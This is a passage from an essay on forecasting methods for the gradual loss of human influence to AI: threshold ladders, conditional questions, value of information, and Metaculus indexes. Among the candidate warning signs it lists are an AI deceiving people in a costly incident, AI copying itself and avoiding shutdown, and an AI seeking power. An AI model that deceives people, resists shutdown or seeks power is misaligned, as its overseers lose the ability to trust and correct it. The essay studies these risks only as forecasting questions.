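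A Yes also doesn't show how far the indicator passed the threshold. The administrative question would resolve Yes whether AI wrongly excluded 5.1% of voters from an election or 60%. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, distinguishes forecasts of whether something happens from the size of the resulting harm or benefit. The difference can be small when outcomes follow a bell curve, but when rare, extreme outcomes account for most of the harm, people with good records on yes-or-no questions may be poor at predicting its size. Nobody knows which pattern a loss of human influence would follow, which is a reason to ask about its size as well.

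### Recovering the distribution with a ladder

Asking about several thresholds on the same indicator recovers much of the information that a single threshold leaves out. If the chance of passing 25% is 16% and the chance of passing 30% is 2%, the chance of ending up between those thresholds is 14%. Repeating the subtraction for each pair of neighbouring thresholds gives a probability distribution for the indicator's value.

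The ladder can also distinguish between two changes that look identical at a single threshold. The chance of passing 25% could rise from 16% to 27% because forecasters expect a higher share, or because they still expect 20% but are less sure of it.

| Threshold | Mean 20, standard deviation 5 | Mean 22, standard deviation 5 | Mean 20, standard deviation 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 84% | 92% | 73% |
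| 20% | 50% | 66% | 50% |
| 25% | 16% | 27% | 27% |
| 30% | 2% | 5% | 11% |

A higher expected share raises the chance of passing each threshold, whereas greater uncertainty lowers the chance of passing 15% and raises the chance of passing 30% about fivefold. A policymaker would want to know which had happened, since greater uncertainty may call for better data before anything else.

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) applied this method to prices on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on events with real money. Separate contracts pay out if monthly inflation exceeds 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and so on. Angelini subtracted neighbouring prices to get the probability of each interval, then estimated the mean by weighting each interval's midpoint by its probability. For the first column of the table, this gives 20.1%, close to the true 20%, if the open intervals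 at either end are assigned midpoints of 12.5% and 32.5%. The choice of those two midpoints matters more when the end intervals hold a lot of the probability.

Actual prices are sometimes inconsistent. If an outdated quote puts the price of "above 0.4%" higher than that of "above 0.3%", the interval between them gets a negative probability. Angelini set these negative probabilities to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%.

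The ladder of thresholds contained information that the mean did not. After inflation came in 0.1 percentage points higher than professional forecasters expected, the market's probability of more than 0.3% the next month was about 4.7 percentage points higher, even after controlling for the professionals' new forecast. The market's mean stayed close to that forecast. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, also value these markets for the distributions they provide. But Angelini studied forecasts made at most 30 days before a regular statistical release. A ladder for 2040 would need traders at every threshold, and the administrative disempowerment question attracted five traders for a single threshold.

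Platforms that accept whole distributions don't need a ladder of thresholds. As of January 2025, 15 people had answered Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems*, about AI doing jobs from end to end in 2030. The median was 9.75%, and the middle half ran from 4.3% to 19.9%. A reader can see that the chance of passing 20% is just under one in four, and can use the same forecast for a threshold of 10%.

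Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* shows why threshold questions help with slow change. In June 2026, the median forecast was that US employment would be 0.9% below its 2025 level by 2030 and 2.2% below it by 2035. Forecasters also gave a one-in-four chance of a fall of at least 6.2% by 2030 and at least 11.3% by 2035. The median changes little between the two dates, but the bad outcomes get considerably worse. Forecasts on whether employment will fall by at least 10% would reflect the growing risk of a large fall, but not the small change in the median.

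### Joining conditions with AND and OR

Adding indicators to a threshold question can also make it less narrow. The administrative question joins its five triggers with OR, so a loss of control in any of five domains can resolve it Yes. But one badly worded trigger can produce a false Yes. Joining the triggers with AND would make a false Yes very unlikely, but the question would then miss almost everything of interest. McCaslin and her co-authors had their question writers look for both kinds of error, and some of the study's other questions use an intermediate rule, such as "at least two".

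Suppose each of five triggers has a 50% chance of firing in a world where people are losing control and a 5% chance in a world where they aren't. If the triggers fire independently, the rules perform as follows.

| Rule for a Yes | Chance of a Yes if people are losing control | Chance of a Yes if they aren't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five (OR) | 97% | 23% |
| At least two of five | 81% | 2% |
| All five (AND) | 3% | Almost zero |

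Requiring two triggers instead of one misses more real cases but removes most of the false alarms. The advantage shrinks if the triggers tend to fire together, as they might if one government used the same software for its banks, borders and elections. If all five always fire together, every rule catches 50% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others.

The OR rule also makes the forecast harder to interpret. Someone who sees 34% on Manifold can't tell whether traders are worried about elections or about age checks on websites. Five separate questions would show this, but would spread a handful of forecasters even more thinly.

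Another question in the study used both rules. An expert had described powerful AI systems wrecking institutions such as democracies while people failed to respond. For a Yes, the writers required both an AI system with certain broad abilities and at least one of five signs of social decline. One sign was a net movement of 2 million people from democratic to autocratic rule, which a coup in a single small country could cause. AI did not have to cause the decline. Because the decline condition was so easy to meet, the answer would depend almost entirely on whether the AI system existed.

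## Conditional questions that link near-term signs to distant outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the administrative disempowerment question because a Yes would be evidence about a later, larger event. A conditional question makes this kind of link explicit, because people forecast one outcome on the assumption that another has happened. The organisers cancel the question if the assumed outcome does not happen.

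Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance that people will have lost most of their influence by 2100, and a 25% chance that governments will let software decide most benefit claims by 2030. They would raise the first estimate to 35% if governments do this by 2030 and lower it to 15% if they don't. Nobody can score the 2100 forecast in time to use the result, but in 2030 everyone will learn which of the two revised estimates applies.

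On a prediction market, the first of these conditional forecasts would be a contract that costs about 35 cents and pays $1 if people lose their influence. If governments don't adopt the software by 2030, everyone gets their money back. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives these refunds as one reason markets have been slow to offer conditional questions. A trader who expects a refund three times out of four also has less reason to do research.

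Forecasts of the 2030 sign can be checked in 2030, but the 35% estimate can't be tested until 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking forecasters again once the near-term questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted. That would show whether forecasters can predict their own reactions, but those reactions could still be mistaken.

### How much a sign is worth

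A useful sign has to be capable of changing a forecaster's mind, and it needs a reasonable chance of appearing. Value of information combines these two requirements in one number. Call the distant outcome U and the near-term sign c. If a forecaster's probability for U moves from p to q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of the move:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

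This is how much better a forecaster who now believes q expects to do, under the logarithmic scoring rule, by reporting q instead of the old p. The value of information is the average size of the move, weighted by how likely each answer is:

Value = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

A forecaster might put U at 2% and c at 10%, and raise U to 8% if c happened. The chance of both happening is 10% × 8% = 0.8%. The remaining 1.2% of U's probability falls in the 90% of cases where c doesn't happen, so P(U|not c) is 1.2 ÷ 90 = 1.33%. A Yes on c is worth 0.0528 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and a No is worth 0.0013. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.1 × 0.0528 + 0.9 × 0.0013 = 0.0064 nats.

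That number is 6.6% of the maximum, 0.0980 nats, which is what this forecaster would gain from learning whether U itself will happen. McCaslin and her co-authors mainly report this percentage, which lets them compare people who start from very different probabilities, since someone who is already almost certain has little left to learn. If c had only a 1% chance of happening and would still raise U to 8%, its value would drop to 0.5% of the maximum.

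The same arithmetic limits how much seeing c can coherently raise the probability of U. The chance that both happen, P(U|c) × P(c), can't exceed P(U). Dividing both sides by P(U) × P(c) shows that the update factor, P(U|c)/P(U), can't exceed 1/P(c). A sign with a 10% chance of appearing can therefore multiply the probability of U by at most ten. In the example, the sign multiplies it by four.

People often break this rule in their first answers, and McCaslin's survey asked them to revise any answers that did. An essay from the same circle of researchers, *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, instead treats the inconsistency as information. Someone who starts at 10% for U, thinks about a related event, and then gives conditional answers that imply 13% has learned something by thinking. But this makes the measure less clear. If they would believe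 13% whether or not the event happened, they would learn nothing about U from its outcome, yet the essay's formula would give it a value of 0.0046 nats.

### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and her co-authors used value of information to test whether interviews with experts produce better questions than forecasting platforms do. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. Most worked through a series of dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, describing a stronger sign for each. The resulting diagram is a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how the risk changes if an event happens or doesn't.

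A team of question writers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of the risk, spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these snap judgments to help choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts who were worried about AI answered random subsets, so each question got four to six expert answers.

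These are the average values for the questions about 2030, as percentages of the maximum:

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused administrative disempowerment | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Developers or experts conclude that a top lab's AI deceived people in a costly incident | 0.98% | 0.85% |
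| AI enters nuclear weapons control, or nuclear experts worry about it | 0.68% | not asked |
| AI passes a well-known Turing test bet (from a platform) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI arms race without a single leader | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year autonomously | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The administrative question came first in both groups. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Two of the popular questions, on whether AI could make films or play chess to a certain standard, were almost useless as signs of extinction. This is unsurprising,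 because people forecast such questions for their own sake and the platforms don't select them as signs of anything else.

The ranking within the table is much less secure than the comparison with the platforms. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, and one superforecaster accounts for most of the top score. This person gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. These answers are coherent, because an event with a 0.5% chance can multiply the risk by up to 200, and this person's estimate rose by a factor of 100. They imply that half of this person's extinction risk came from scenarios in which administrative disempowerment happens, and they give the question 25% of the maximum value.

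The other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%, and their average update factor was 1, meaning no change. Without the eighth forecaster's answer, the administrative question would fall below the next four questions in the table, assuming their scores stayed the same. Its advantage over the platform questions would shrink from nine times to about six. McCaslin and her co-authors keep the answer, arguing that one unusual person in a group of eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is possible, but a group of eight is too small to show how large the faction is.

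The group averages are also misleading about what individual forecasters believed. On average, the superforecasters gave administrative disempowerment a 16% chance and said it would multiply the risk of extinction by 13. No coherent forecaster could believe both, because an event with a 16% chance can multiply the risk by at most 6.25. With their average starting risk of 0.25%, the two figures would imply a 0.5% chance of disempowerment followed by extinction, twice the chance of extinction by any route. The contradiction arises because the probabilities and the factors were averaged separately. The forecaster whose estimate of extinction risk would have risen by the largest factor thought disempowerment very unlikely, while those who thought it fairly likely would have changed their estimates very little.

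The experts' top ranking for this question is based on five answers, and an outlier also helped it, although most of the five rated the question well. The researchers may also have dropped better questions when they drew up the shortlist. Five colleagues who knew the experts' views stood in for them at that stage, and their ratings of the 2030 questions tended strongly in the opposite direction from the experts' own.

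The experts also found later signs far more informative. Questions about 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those about 2030 (p = .043). The most informative question, at 14.7%, was whether by 2070 there would still be no AI system that was both generally capable and demonstrably aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. The most informative sign may not be the most useful, though, because a warning in 2070 leaves much less time to act than one in 2030.

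To see how signs combine, the researchers asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. Two were the questions about administrative disempowerment and dangerous pathogens. The other two were whether AI would kill over a million people without an effective response, and whether developers would shut down an expensive AI system that had sought power. The group's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four happened and fall to 0.3 times that value if none did. By the time of this exercise, the group's average starting risk had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, entirely because two people changed their minds. One went from 1% to 4.2%, a bigger change in percentage points than most of the signs would have caused.

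For gradual disempowerment, the study's most serious limitation is that its target outcome is extinction, which the researchers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, with AI as a proximate cause. The question would resolve No even if eight billion people lived comfortably but had no say over anything. This may be why some of the questions closest to gradual disempowerment scored poorly. AI taking over the work of top executives, for example, may be strong evidence about who runs companies but weak evidence about extinction. A question about whether that would happen, or whether research productivity would rise unusually, scored 0.26% with superforecasters and 1.12% with experts.

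Researchers could repeat the exercise with loss of human influence as the target. They wouldn't need an official way to resolve it, because value of information is calculated from forecasters' current beliefs. They would still need to define it clearly enough that forecasters had the same outcome in mind. Otherwise, two people could rate the same sign differently only because one was thinking of elections and the other of jobs.

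### Signs that might settle an argument

A sign can be informative without reducing a disagreement. If one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 0.12%, and both would double their estimates after some event, the gap between them would double too. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses a second metric, the value of discrimination, to measure how much of a disagreement the answer to a question is expected to remove.

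The Forecasting Research Institute applied this measure in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, debated and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

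The two groups barely converged. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason. One of the best near-term questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair). Another strong candidate was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The results later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

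The institute suggests that a single question is unlikely to settle a disagreement this large, because if one could, the participants would already disagree less. This reasoning doesn't hold in general, since two people could disagree about 2100 only because they expect different things by 2030, and then a few years would settle the matter. But these participants mostly disagreed about what would happen later. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

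That last question is closer to gradual disempowerment than any question in the conditional trees study, and the two sides' answers to it are 405 years apart. The project also found that near-term economic effects of AI, which are among the easiest signs to measure, did little to separate the two sides. The two sides were disagreeing about catastrophe, so the same signs might be more useful in a disagreement about influence over the economy.

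### Assuming AGI or rapid progress

If people agree that powerful AI is coming but disagree about its consequences, forecasters can make its arrival the condition of a question. They can then predict what happens next without having to guess when it will arrive.

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Unless otherwise stated, forecasters assume that AGI has not caused extinction. In July 2026, the median forecast for the US employment-to-population ratio was 39.7%, about a third below today's ratio, with the middle half of the distribution between 17.7% and 55.6%. Metaculus' employment forecasts for 2030 and 2035 show much less change, but they also cover futures in which AGI comes late or affects employment slowly.

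Other questions in the series are about power more directly. In late 2025, 59 forecasters put the chance at 6% on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024), and 142 put it at 2% on the same user's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024). Both questions are scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2036. If AGI arrives after the start of 2031, five years will not have passed by the scheduled date, so Metaculus would have to wait longer or annul the questions.

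Forecasters can interpret "AGI" differently when a question uses it as a condition. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) instead described three scenarios for AI ability by 2030. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for the probability of each scenario, then for economic forecasts assuming each one. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability.

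The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Without any assumption about progress, the median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5%, slightly above standard projections. Assuming rapid progress, economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. The experts attributed about half of the fall in participation, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

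The survey can also show why economists disagree. Someone who expects little change might think that AI will progress slowly, or that even very capable AI will have modest effects. Karger and his co-authors split the variance of the forecasts and found that long-run disagreement was mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy rather than how fast AI would improve. Learning in 2030 which scenario had happened would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved, much as the near-term questions did in the adversarial collaboration.

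The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and respondents chose the one that fitted best overall. By 2030, AI might reach the rapid level in programming but only the slow level in household robotics. Someone would then have to judge which scenario had happened before anyone could score the forecasts that assume it.

### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

Comparing two conditional forecasts, one assuming a pause in AI development and one assuming no pause, can badly mislead a government that wants to know whether a pause would make a disaster less likely. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch's account of its own forecasting product, gives an example. Its writer asked Claude Opus 5 for the probability that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The answer was about 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause before the end of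 2026, and about 8% if it didn't.

The model gave the legislation a 1.5% chance of passing. Its explanation was that only a severe shock could get the bill through Congress so quickly, so a pause would probably mean that something had already gone very wrong, not that the pause itself would cause damage. Both conditional forecasts could be good, but a policymaker who subtracted one from the other would conclude that the pause was dangerous.

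A made-up example shows how large this distortion can be. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 contain a shock, and a pause halves the chance of disaster whether or not a shock occurs.

| Futures | With a pause | Disaster if paused | Without a pause | Disaster if not paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 50 | 40% | 50 | 80% |
| No shock | 20 | 5% | 880 | 10% |
| All | 70 | 30% | 930 | 14% |

The pause halves the risk of disaster in both rows, but disaster is twice as likely overall with a pause as without one because most pauses occur in futures with a shock. To find the effect of the pause, an analyst would have to keep the chance of a shock at 10% in both cases. If every future had a pause, the risk would be 10% × 40% + 90% × 5% = 8.5%. If none did, it would be 10% × 80% + 90% × 10% = 17%.

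Correlation is often enough for an early warning. A smoke alarm is useful even though smoke doesn't cause the fire, and McCaslin and her co-authors didn't require their signs to cause extinction. But correlation isn't enough when people treat the sign as something to change, because changing it may not affect the outcome. Banning software from deciding benefit claims might reduce the loss of human influence, or it might only remove a visible sign that the government is automating everything else.

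FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the instructions for a related tool, treats a condition as irrelevant to the outcome if the two conditional forecasts are nearly equal. That rule makes sense for signs but not for decisions. In the made-up example, the two forecasts could be equal if the link between shocks and pauses were somewhat weaker. A pause would then be useless as a sign but would still halve the risk.

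### Getting from correlation to cause

FutureSearch credits a 2022 essay by the blogger Dynomight with a list of partial remedies, including randomising the decision, waiting for a natural experiment, using the order of events and controlling for other causes. Randomising is the most reliable where it is possible, but it isn't possible for whether the world gets AGI. If a benefit agency chose at random which of its offices would use AI, those offices would differ from the others only by chance, and conditional forecasts about the two groups would measure AI's effect.

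Alexander describes a way to control for other causes using AI forecasters. They would estimate the probability of every combination of the decision, the outcome and other relevant facts, such as whether a shock has occurred. An analyst could then compare futures that differ only in the decision, as in the table above. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel, but an AI could estimate them all for a higher computing cost. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

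The approach depends on including the right variables. Leaving out the shock would restore the original error, but including a consequence of the decision can also mislead. For example, if a pause prevents disasters by slowing the spread of AI, comparing only futures in which AI is equally widespread would hide that benefit.

FutureSearch's remedy is to tell its AI forecaster to imagine advising the person about to decide, and to consider each option as a separate hypothetical. It claims this works when a particular person is deciding, has supplied the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grant fits these conditions well, but gradual disempowerment fits them badly because many firms and governments make the decisions over decades and could reverse most of them one at a time. FutureSearch has tested its underlying forecaster on ordinary questions, but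 its only evidence for the causal version is its own observation that the reasoning looks like a good human adviser's. It also says it has not fixed the pause example.

### How well AI forecasters handle conditions

AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that doesn't show they can handle conditional ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before November 2026 and found that AI systems then did significantly worse on conditional questions, as though they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. A new test should give a better answer within a few months.

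One possible weakness is that answers to related questions contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns and calculated how much profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and one exists only if the probabilities contradict each other. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two combined. The separate probabilities add up to only 78.33%, so a gambler could buy the two separate bets, sell the combined one and be sure of a profit.

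The guaranteed profit was about 100 times as large for the worst model as for the best. For the best model, the profit rose when questions linked two stocks or several days. Adding a news headline also made that model less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase its incoherence tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar studied returns over a few days, not distant conditional outcomes. But a conditional tree consists entirely of linked probabilities, and Alexander's proposal would need about a thousand of them.

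Small errors in a joint probability distort the conditional probability most when the condition is unlikely. In FutureSearch's example, a 62% chance of damage given a 1.5% chance of a pause implies a 0.93% chance of both. If the model's estimate of that joint chance had been half a percentage point lower or higher, the conditional probability would have been 29% or 95%, respectively.

Testing causal forecasts is harder still, because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute gets around this with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) give forecasters a report on a game at turn 60 and ask about later turns. To test a causal forecast, they copy the saved game, change one thing, let the game continue, and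 compare the forecast of the change's consequences with what happens in the altered game.

The first trials used two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. Nine AI models answered the same questions with and without being told of the change. On average, every model's forecasts were slightly closer to what happened in the altered game when it was told.

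A separate check with Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. An irrelevant condition hardly changed its Brier score (0.165, compared with 0.169 for the ordinary question). When the condition was the real change of government, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The model clearly responded to the content of the condition, not just to the word "if".

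Lee and his co-authors call these trials demonstrations. The game has fixed rules and scripted opponents, which makes it much simpler than a society whose members adapt to AI. They also scored each forecast against only one continuation of the game. Replaying the same position many times would reveal the actual probabilities, but they leave that for later. Their first release also has no conditional questions based on what happens naturally across many games, so researchers can't yet use Freeciv to measure how often an AI mistakes a correlation for an effect.

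## Combining many questions into an index or a hidden variable

In the conditional trees study, even the best question about 2030 gave superforecasters less than 4% of the information they would get from learning the distant outcome. A slow loss of influence may cause only small changes in any one place, such as a few more benefit claims that no official reads. One such change is weak evidence, but thirty in the same direction would be hard to explain by chance.

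Metaculus combines forecasts on related questions into what it calls indexes. Hickman (2025) argues in *Announcing Indexes* that the most important questions, such as whether the world will be ready for AGI, tend to be hard to define precisely. An index's author therefore picks precise questions that bear on the vague one, gives each a weight, and decides whether a Yes should raise or lower the index. The index is the weighted average of the forecasts, on a scale from −100 to 100. The weights can come from a calculation such as value of information, but Hickman also allows them to be "vibes-based".

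For Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, participants in a November 2024 workshop imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that they could ask an oracle three questions about the world just before then. They narrowed their suggestions to eight questions, and each person divided ten points among them. Metaculus also runs an AI Diffusion Index, with 21 questions about how quickly society will adopt AI. The best-developed index is about another gradual process, the erosion of democracy.

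### Thirty-nine questions about American democracy

Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) has 39 questions in six areas: electoral integrity, political rights, civil liberties, the rule of law, checks and balances, and the integrity of information. Each question is about whether a specific, observable event will happen within a two-year period. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists at Dartmouth and elsewhere that has monitored democratic norms in the United States since 2017, chose the questions.

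Bright Line Watch links the questions to democratic principles. Under the principle that losing politicians concede defeat, for example, one question is about candidates for governor or senator and another is about presidential candidates. A different question is whether two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, will both give odds above 20% that a major party nominates a former president who has already won twice. Forecasters also predict how Bright Line Watch's experts will rate American democracy, but that fortieth question is not part of the index.

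In Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, the blogger Scott Alexander counts 153 questions, probably counting each one once for every period it covers. Metaculus' *White House directs agencies to target ≥3 presidential critics in these years?* has four periods. Metaculus filled in the answers for 2021–22 and 2023–24 afterwards, and people forecast 2025–26 and 2027–28. Counting 39 questions over four periods would make 156, but a few don't apply to every period because two of the four contain no presidential election.

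All 39 questions have the same weight, so the index is the average of their probabilities. A value of 40% means that forecasters expect about 16 of the 39 events to happen, and this is true whether or not the events are related.

Weighting questions equally is still a judgment about their importance. If the chance that the president suspends habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) rose from 5% to 50%, the index would rise by 45 ÷ 39 = 1.2 points. The same increase in the chance of three competitive races going without a debate would raise the index just as much. Equal weights also limit how much a badly written question can distort the index, because no single answer can move it by more than 2.6 points.

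### The fall from 47% to 39%

Alexander likes the index because probabilities can move before anything irreversible happens. A record of past elections can look the same for a country with a 10% chance of cancelling the next one and a country with a 50% chance. The questions are also public, so sceptics can inspect them, whereas older democracy indices depend more on expert opinion.

The index for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in November and December 2025. It started to fall in mid-December and later settled at 39%, meaning forecasters expected about three fewer of the events. Alexander suggests two reasons for the fall. One is that the November special elections went smoothly and Donald Trump's preferred candidates lost. The other is that a grand jury declined to indict Letitia James, one of Trump's opponents. Alexander respects the graph because he learned something non-obvious from it that made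 some sense in retrospect.

Almost any movement makes some sense in retrospect, though, and the index may have fallen because the crowd of forecasters and their incentives were changing. Bright Line Watch and Metaculus formally launched the index on December 11, 2025, just as it began to fall, and from the next day forecasters could win part of a $10,000 prize pool for accuracy.

One Metaculus forecast fell from 80% to 58% as the number of forecasters grew from 48 to 103. The question was whether Justice Department leaders would override normal procedures in 2025–26 to pursue an opponent of the president (*Will senior DOJ leaders override normal procedures*, 2025). News could also have caused the drop, but the question later resolved Yes.

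At least the passage of time can't explain the fall, because 2027–28 had not begun. It does affect the forecasts for 2025–26, as Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) points out. Suppose an event had a 30% chance of happening during 2026, with the same risk every day. If it had not happened by August 11, with 142 days left, its chance by the end of the year would be 1 − 0.7^(142/365), or 13%. The forecast would have more than halved even though the daily risk had not changed. Bright Line Watch corrects for this by converting forecasts to the risk over 100 days, and finds that most have been fairly stable since January.

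By then, 11 of the 37 events it was tracking for 2025–26 had occurred. Forecasters had overlooked two of them. They gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign, although former vice admiral Nancy Lacore had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. They also gave a 13% chance that a cabinet agency would award a $100 million benefit to a company that had spent $1 million on a group linked to the president. The Department of Homeland Security had already awarded such a contract to GEO Group, which had given $1 million to a pro-Trump fund.

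AI forecasting systems pointed out both cases, and Metaculus resolved the questions as Yes. Raising 7% and 13% to 100% adds (93 + 87) ÷ 37 = 4.9 points to the average. Overlooking two news items had therefore made the 2025–26 figure too low by more than half the fall that Alexander tried to explain. The same systems also flagged a question about mergers that misdescribed what the regulators do, and Metaculus annulled it.

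Many of the questions are about attempts to weaken democracy, whether or not they succeed. Bright Line Watch therefore asked experts to assume that certain attempts had happened and to forecast the results. If the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure, the experts forecast a 79% chance of charges in the first case but only a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. An index of attempts could rise while courts and officials were blocking nearly all of them. Anyone building an index of AI's influence would likewise have to choose between counting the decisions that governments hand to AI and counting those that people can no longer take back.

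### Who chose the questions, and when

Critics mainly worry about bias in choosing the questions. Alexander points to the questions on bribery, which mention spending on a cryptocurrency linked to the president. Only Republicans have used that route so far, so an index that left it out would have missed a Republican form of corruption. But nobody can prove that the writers searched equally hard for Democratic forms. Larks, commenting on Metaculus's announcement, went further and described the list as things that left-wing academics thought the current administration might do.

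Metaculus replied that it would reconsider calling Bright Line Watch nonpartisan, but defended the group's record. Bright Line Watch's experts had rated democracy less harshly than the public did during Trump's first term, and its reports had also criticised the Biden administration. The project also tests those experts by comparing their forecasts with what happens. These are good reasons to trust the group's honesty, but honest people can still overlook abuses by the side they prefer. A better test would be to have a team with different politics write a second list of questions. If both indexes rose and fell together, the choice of questions would matter much less.

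A reader of Astral Codex Ten thought the index was too sensitive to the choice of questions to give early warning, because it had no question about convicting a presidential candidate of a crime that prosecutors normally ignore. Another reader replied that a similar question already existed. That question, Metaculus' *DOJ to indict high-profile US president opponent in these years?*, counts against the Biden years, since its answer for 2023–24 is Yes. This is evidence against the claim that the writers left out everything that would embarrass Democrats, though it doesn't establish that the list is balanced.

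Filling in the history creates a separate problem, even if the writers have no political views. Imagine 100 possible abuses, each with a 20% chance of happening in any two-year period, so nothing is getting worse. In 2025, the writers choose the 20 that are happening and 20 that aren't. Their index is 50% for the current period but averages only 20% for every earlier one, so a graph would show a steep decline in democracy.

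Alexander accepts this objection and thinks it is hard to conclude anything from the figures for 2021–24, because writers might have found it boring to ask about things that had already happened, or exciting to ask about new threats. He trusts the forecasts more. But four events had already happened by the launch, so 2025–26 has some of the same problem. In the imaginary example, the index would drop back to about 20% in 2027–28, which would look like a recovery.

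The historical answers themselves can also be contentious. The index records a No for 2023–24 on whether Justice Department leaders overrode normal procedures to protect the president, his family or his allies. Larks disputed this because the department had offered President Biden's son what Larks considered a very lenient plea deal. Metaculus' reply didn't address that case.

Alexander expects bias in the list to matter less over time, because any slant comes from the politics of 2025 and the parties may have swapped some of their bad habits by 2035. This only works if the list stays fixed, but a fixed list gradually misses new kinds of threat. He would like Metaculus to adopt a policy on adding questions. One option is to keep the original index running and start a second one, with a few years of overlap so readers can see how much of any difference comes from the new questions.

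### What a hundred determined people could do

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so Alexander asks what would happen if a hundred Democrats joined and gave the most pessimistic answer to everything. Metaculus told him that it had good security and that a median is harder to manipulate than a mean.

One question in the index was whether a party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a 2026 state election. After 86 people had forecast, the combined probability was 3.5%. Suppose all 86 had answered 3.5% and 20 attackers then answered 99%. The mean would rise to 21.5%, but the median would stay at 3.5%. But with 100 attackers, the median would be 99%, because they would outnumber everyone else. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, so a sudden attack could succeed with fewer people.

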